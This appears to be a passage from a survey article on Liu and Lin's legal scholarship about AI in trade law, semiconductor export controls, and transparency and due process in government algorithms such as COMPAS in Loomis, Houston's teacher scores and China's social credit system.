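Liu and Lin then imagine a more capable ROSS that the law recognises as a person and that travels abroad in a robot body. WTO law divides trade in services into four "modes": supply across a border, consumption abroad, a commercial presence in another country, and the movement of natural persons who provide the service. The robot fits none of these, because it does not supply its service from abroad, its clients have not gone abroad to get it, it has no local office, and it is not a natural person. Liu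 and Lin suggest extending the last mode to "electronic persons" or creating a new category. Without legal personhood, however, most of the problem does not arise, because software that gives advice over the internet can be treated as a service supplied across a border.

They point out that Britain grants copyright in computer-generated works while the United States and Australia require a human author, so countries with the British rule must protect foreigners' works without getting the same protection in return.

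### Coherence clauses and sandboxes

In 2018, before they wrote about AI and trade, Liu and Lin published a survey of regulatory coherence clauses in American, EU and Chinese trade agreements and a second article on whether China could accept such clauses. The Harvard article shows that these clauses appealed to them because a treaty can press governments to make AI rules that are rational, consistent and technically informed while leaving them free to reach different results.

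But procedures also reflect local institutions. Rules on consultation and impact assessment that were designed for independent agencies may not suit a country where parliament controls lawmaking. In a 2022 article, Liu and Lin described constitutional traditions as limits on how far trade agreements can standardise rulemaking. The case for deference therefore also applies to the procedural rules they prefer to harmonisation.

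Their model for informal cooperation comes from finance. Britain's regulatory sandbox for new financial products spread to many other countries. Regulators signed agreements to share what they learned, and in January 2019 a group of them launched the Global Financial Innovation Network. In their 2020 article with Tsai, Lin and Liu studied the spread and limits of sandboxes. The Harvard article presents the network as a prime example of what AI regulators could do. The network may not be a good guide to the hardest AI disputes, though, because financial regulators mostly share goals, such as useful new products that don't cheat customers, while governments may disagree about whose life a self-driving car should save.

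The 2021 volume that Lin edited with Peng and Streinz extended the inquiry from the WTO to international economic law in general. The editors opened it with a "research and policy agenda". Their subtitle, "Disruption, Regulation, and Reconfiguration", suggests that they expected AI both to change this body of law and to be regulated by it.

### Protectionism and weak rights

Deference to local values is risky because a government can present almost any trade barrier as an expression of its culture, and the foreign companies that lose sales have no vote there. Deference can also protect governments from criticism at their own citizens' expense. Liu and Lin touch on this problem when they ask whether the EU could ban Chinese cars that made life-and-death decisions using China's social credit system, but they leave the question open.

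Lin and Liu put some limits on deference. They accept that human rights offer a promising baseline for many, and they don't reject cooperation to make trade easier. Liu defended the article in a November 2023 interview with Pallister of Singapore Management University's research office. He said the WTO's existing principles, such as necessity and non-discrimination, still apply to AI, although no case had yet tested them. He expected regulators' approaches to converge gradually as they shared experience, as had happened in finance. He thought it was too early for binding treaties on AI.

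This answer works better for protectionism than for rights. Necessity and non-discrimination help tribunals catch rules that favour domestic companies while claiming another purpose, but they don't test whether a government is treating its own people badly. In the same interview, Liu said that facial recognition can help the police catch criminals and can also become a powerful tool of authoritarian control. He wanted governments to decide what to ban case by case, and accepted that countries might use different criteria. That leaves open what trade law should do when a government's criteria are the problem.

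Enforcing the principles, even against protectionism, requires a tribunal whose rulings the losing government cannot block. The WTO has had none since the Appellate Body stopped working. Liu conceded that the WTO was losing influence, and saw its remaining value partly as a place for governments to exchange views. Without working appeals, governments already have much of the freedom that Liu and Lin want trade law to give them, whether their reasons are good or bad.

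### Chips and the security exception

Lin and Liu have recently moved from studying AI software to studying the chips that run it. "Techno-Geopolitics and Semi-conductor Chokepoints", published in the *Journal of World Investment & Trade* in 2025, looks beyond the WTO dispute between China and the United States. China began the dispute in December 2022, two months after the United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

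WTO law generally forbids bans and quotas on exports. But its security exception lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, for example in a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that only the government concerned can judge whether the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed since 2019 and examined for themselves whether there was an emergency. The American view would require tribunals to defer completely to the government, whereas under the public morals exception a tribunal decides whether a measure is necessary.

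The American controls put Taiwan, which sells chips to both sides, in a difficult position. National Tsing Hua University lists two talks that Lin and Liu gave in November 2024, one on Taiwan's "regulatory dilemma" and the other on its "silicon tightrope". In March 2025 they argued in *The Diplomat* for a semiconductor agreement between Taiwan and the United States. That June, Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese firms now need a licence to supply them. In a second *Diplomat* article, on 1 July, Lin and Liu described Taiwan's alignment with American-led controls as a "strategic bet".

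An agreement between two governments is the kind of small-group arrangement that Liu and Lin recommended for AI in 2020. They hoped such arrangements would produce ideas the whole WTO could use. Governments coordinate export controls for a different purpose, to keep technology away from another WTO member.

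## Transparency and accountability when governments use algorithms

Trade secrets can stop a defendant from checking a score that a judge uses at sentencing, just as they could stop a government from checking an imported car. Liu, Lin and Chen (2019) examined this problem through an American case in *Beyond State v Loomis*. They argued that governments were handing public functions to machines with too little control, which put transparency, equal protection and due process at risk. Due process is the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes away someone's liberty or property.

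### The Loomis case

In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. The judge cited the scores but later said the sentence would have been the same without them. Chan (2024) therefore overstates the role of COMPAS in *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law* by writing that the court based the sentence on three bar charts of scores, each on a scale from one to ten.

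In a chapter of *Money, Power, and AI* (2023), edited by Bednarz and Zalnieriute, the legal scholar Tatiana Cutts describes what goes into the scores. The software's general scale for reoffending takes into account a person's age, drug use, criminal associates and problems at school or work. One question is how hard it is for the person to find a job above minimum wage. The company that owns COMPAS acknowledges that such answers correlate strongly with poverty and unstable housing. The formula is a trade secret, so Loomis and the court saw the scores but not how the software had produced them.

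Loomis argued that this secrecy kept him from testing the scores' accuracy, that he had a right to an individualised sentence, and that the software improperly took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. The majority considered it sufficient that outside studies had verified the software's statistical accuracy and that Loomis could see his own answers and results. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required pre-sentence reports to include written warnings about the software's limits. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017).

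The warnings require a lot from judges. *Injustice Ex Machina*, an article published by the *UCLA Law Review*, quotes a concurring opinion by Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers. A trial judge with less time is unlikely to learn more.

Liu and colleagues distinguish a "legal black box", created by secrecy, from a "technical black box", an algorithm that is hard to understand even with access to its code. A court can address secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a government can avoid it by refusing to buy secret tools, but neither step makes a complicated model understandable. Loomis mainly faced a legal black box, since most risk tools in American courts were fairly simple statistical models. Liu and colleagues assessed several proposals for making algorithmic decisions accountable, and called for institutions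 with enough technical knowledge to balance the benefits of automation against its drawbacks.

### Why one person can get different scores

Lin and Liu developed a more specific proposal with data scientists at Tsing Hua. In *Forks over knives*, Greene, Shmueli and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same person would have received a different score if a tool's designers had made other, equally reasonable choices. They call such differences "predictive inconsistency". The article is conceptual and draws on research in statistics, law and criminology. It does not rerun any tool on real data, so it does not estimate how much a typical person's score would change.

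One example is the Iowa case *State v. Gordon*, in which a tool with three risk categories rated Gordon high-risk for another sexual offence, while a second tool with five categories rated Gordon average. The gap may partly come from the labels, because the two sets of categories don't line up, but a judge still reads one rating as "high" and the other as "average".

Designers first have to decide what counts as reoffending. Tools and studies have used a new arrest, conviction or prison term within two, three or five years of the earlier crime, arrest, conviction or imprisonment. Those options alone allow 36 definitions. When researchers tested a tool for predicting violence over 3.5, 6 and 10 years, the share of people who had committed a new violent crime rose from 15% to 31% and then 43%, and the tool's measured performance changed greatly.

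Designers next choose the data and the predictors. The designer of a Minnesota tool used records on 11,375 men released from prison between 2003 and 2006, considered more than 100 predictors and kept eight. These choices determine the group a person is compared with. Greene and colleagues illustrate this with *United States v. Shonubi*, a 1995 case in which a court had to estimate how much heroin a Nigerian man had smuggled through New York's JFK Airport on seven earlier trips. The court could have used figures for all smugglers at JFK, for Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or for smugglers in general. Using each group would have produced a different estimate, and the estimate affected the sentence.

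Finally, designers turn a probability into a category, for example by calling everyone between 50% and 99% "high risk". Agencies often adjust the results until the scores are distributed as they expected or wanted. Newer methods add another source of variation, because some machine-learning models give different answers when rerun on the same data from a different random starting point.

Greene and colleagues want to measure how designers' choices affect a tool's scores by using multiverse analysis, a method from psychology in which researchers run every reasonable version of an analysis instead of choosing one. Designers would list their choices, and experts from several fields would decide which alternatives are reasonable after hearing from the people the tool is likely to score. The designers would then build a model for each combination, set minimum standards of accuracy and fairness,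 and score the same people with every model that meets those standards. Each person would get a range of scores and a record of which choices affected their scores. If the range is too wide, the agency could decline to score that person or abandon the tool.

For a defendant like Loomis, such a range could be more useful than the formula, which shows only how one set of choices led to one score. Greene and colleagues compare the range with the "but for" test in negligence law, which asks whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A defendant could similarly argue that the score would have been lower but for a particular design decision. Under the reasoning in *Loomis*, a defendant can check every answer on the questionnaire but may never learn that another defensible definition of reoffending would have changed the result.

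Greene and colleagues concede several weaknesses in the method. It covers only the choices that designers can vary, so it gives a lower limit on the inconsistency. It misses, for instance, differences in how police record arrests or how officers conduct interviews. Trade secrets and privacy may prevent the analysis altogether.

A narrow range of scores doesn't prove that a score is fair. Public agencies hold more data on poor families than on rich ones, so a tool for predicting child abuse may score poor families more consistently. Its supporters could treat that consistency as a reason to keep using it on them. The range also depends on which alternatives the experts consider "reasonable", because a short list will make almost any tool look stable. And people who believe that someone should be punished only for what they have done will object to sentencing based on a forecast, however stable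 it is.

Greene and colleagues don't want to remove all inconsistency, because people in a diverse society disagree about which differences between two cases matter. Their argument resembles Liu and Lin's case for tolerating different national rules on AI. But a defendant who receives an inconsistent sentence has to serve it, and can't negotiate the way a government can over another country's rule.

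### Teachers in Houston

In his 2023 chapter "Sorting Teachers Out", Lin discussed a more successful challenge to a secret formula. From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district appraised teachers partly by value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress in tests. A private company calculated the scores with its own software, and the district could dismiss teachers with low scores. The teachers' union sued. Experts with limited access to the source code concluded that teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores.

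In 2017 a federal court dismissed most of the union's claims but let the procedural due process claim go ahead, because teachers could not replicate or challenge their scores. The judge was also worried about accuracy, since the scores depended on one another and a mistake about one teacher could change the result for every other teacher in the district. Lin writes that the court found a due process violation, which slightly overstates the ruling, because the court had only refused to reject the claim before trial. The parties then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said in a press release that the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

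In *Loomis*, the majority accepted studies showing that COMPAS was accurate across many people, but the Houston judge wanted each teacher to be able to check their own score. A tool can meet the first standard without meeting the second, because a formula that works well on average can still be wrong about a particular person.

Lin thinks the Houston ruling "only scratches the surface". It applies to public employers, so it gives little help to workers at private companies, many of whom have no large union to pay for a lawsuit. He also objects that the court did not treat secrecy or automation as a problem in itself. That is a little harsh, since the judge presented the case as a conflict between the company's secrecy and the teachers' right to due process, and thought the district should be stopped from using the scores. Under that remedy, a government that can't explain a decision may have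 to make it another way, even if the company keeps its secret.

Lin also cites research by Julie Cullen and others, which found that more low-performing teachers left after the district introduced the system, mostly from low-achieving schools. But the departures were too poorly targeted to improve pupils' results meaningfully, and publishing the formula would not have changed that.

### China's social credit system

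China's social credit system raises a different problem, because publicity is one of its punishments. *Rule of Trust* (Chen, Lin and Liu, 2018) describes how government agencies collect records on people and organisations under an 18-digit code and share them through a national platform, which connected 37 central bodies and local governments across the country. The agencies put those who break certain rules on public blacklists and those they consider trustworthy on "redlists". Many agencies then jointly punish people and organisations on the blacklists and reward those on the redlists. The recorded breaches range from ignoring a court judgment to traffic violations.

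Chen and colleagues call this way of governing the "rule of trust". They object that "trust" is too vague for people to know what the state will punish, and that the joint sanctions are added to penalties the law already provides. People can look up their own records on a government website, which is an improvement on the secret personnel files of earlier decades, which nobody could correct. But this access doesn't make the rules clearer or the penalties more proportionate.

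Chen and colleagues also corrected foreign news reports, noting that the system did not use AI or automated decisions at the time and did not give each person a score. They were more worried about a future version that might add facial recognition and predictive policing.

Later research has challenged other parts of their account. They described a financial credit scheme that grew into a much wider programme after the early 2000s. Chun Peng (2024), in *Building a High-Trust Society*, argues instead that the government planned a comprehensive answer to China's crisis of trust from the beginning and carried it out step by step. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, the system's main purpose had become enforcing existing laws and regulations, and the Communist Party had included the system in its plan for a "rule of law society". This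 weakens the 2018 warning that the "rule of trust" might replace government by law, but it does not answer the complaint about excessive punishment, since a state can also enforce existing laws too harshly.

### How far transparency helps

Lin had doubts about transparency from the start of this work. In August 2018 he gave a talk in Taipei on the "promises and limits" of algorithmic transparency in *Loomis*. National Tsing Hua University lists seven more talks he gave on transparency between July 2022 and June 2024, and a 2024 book chapter he wrote in Chinese on the difficulty of making automated decisions transparent. At the European University Institute in January 2024, he asked whether the link between transparency and trustworthiness was "overvalued".

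The cases give some support to that suspicion. Loomis would have learned little from disclosure about the alternatives the designers had rejected, and disclosure does not help people on a Chinese blacklist who already know why they are there. It also places the burden on the person affected. Greene and colleagues note that members of the public may lack the knowledge or motivation to help set standards for these tools, and suggest that a specialised government agency could set them.

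Other safeguards depend on disclosure, though. Transparency may be overrated as proof that a system deserves trust, but it is often the only way to find out that a system is untrustworthy. Nobody outside the company can run a multiverse analysis without the designers' data and code, and the Houston teachers could support their claim because experts had seen part of the software. A duty to disclose can also help before anyone is harmed, since an agency that expects to explain a tool in public has a reason to test it before buying.

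Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, thinks the existing legal standard is modest and that agencies can meet it. In his chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's volume, he argues that an agency need only explain in general terms how an algorithm works and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. He compares the algorithm to a thermometer. An official who fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works.

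The thermometer comparison works best where someone can check the reading. Two good thermometers in the same cold store will agree, but the two tools in *State v. Gordon* apparently disagreed. Value-added scores are even harder to check, because there is no independent measure of how much a teacher contributed. However, Coglianese expects agencies to show that they considered the main design options and audited the results, which brings him closer to Greene and colleagues than the comparison suggests. He also wants automated governments to give people a chance to speak to a human. Lin has a similar worry about automated appraisal, which he thinks dehumanises the relationship between managers and workers.

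### The EU's AI Act and Taiwan

The European Union included duties of this kind in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. That year Lin spoke at a conference of Taiwan's Ministry of Justice about what the Act's transparency requirements can and cannot do, and what they might mean for Taiwan. In 2025 he published a 119-page article in Chinese in Academia Sinica's law journal on the Act's institutional design, rules and limits as a way of governing AI.

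The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, including some forms of social scoring and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as many of those that evaluate workers or help judges apply the law. Companies must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the results. People significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for an explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

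In a case like Houston's, a teacher with that right would learn that the score had counted and roughly why. The teacher would not necessarily be able to recalculate the score, which was what the American court cared about. The right also does not require anyone to disclose what score another reasonable design would have produced.

Taiwan passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. The Act lists transparency and explainability among its principles but leaves most of the detailed duties to later rules, so the government still has to decide how much to take from Europe. Lin has argued in his work on trade law that countries should be free to regulate AI in their own way, which counts against copying the EU's AI Act wholesale. In 2016 he also wrote about the limits of "regulatory borrowing" in Taiwan's food safety reforms.

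Lin has also applied the questions raised in *Loomis* to Taiwan's courts. In 2022 he published a two-part article on the development and limits of "smart courts", and he and Kuan-Lin Ho have written a chapter on AI sentencing tools in Taiwan for a forthcoming Cambridge handbook.
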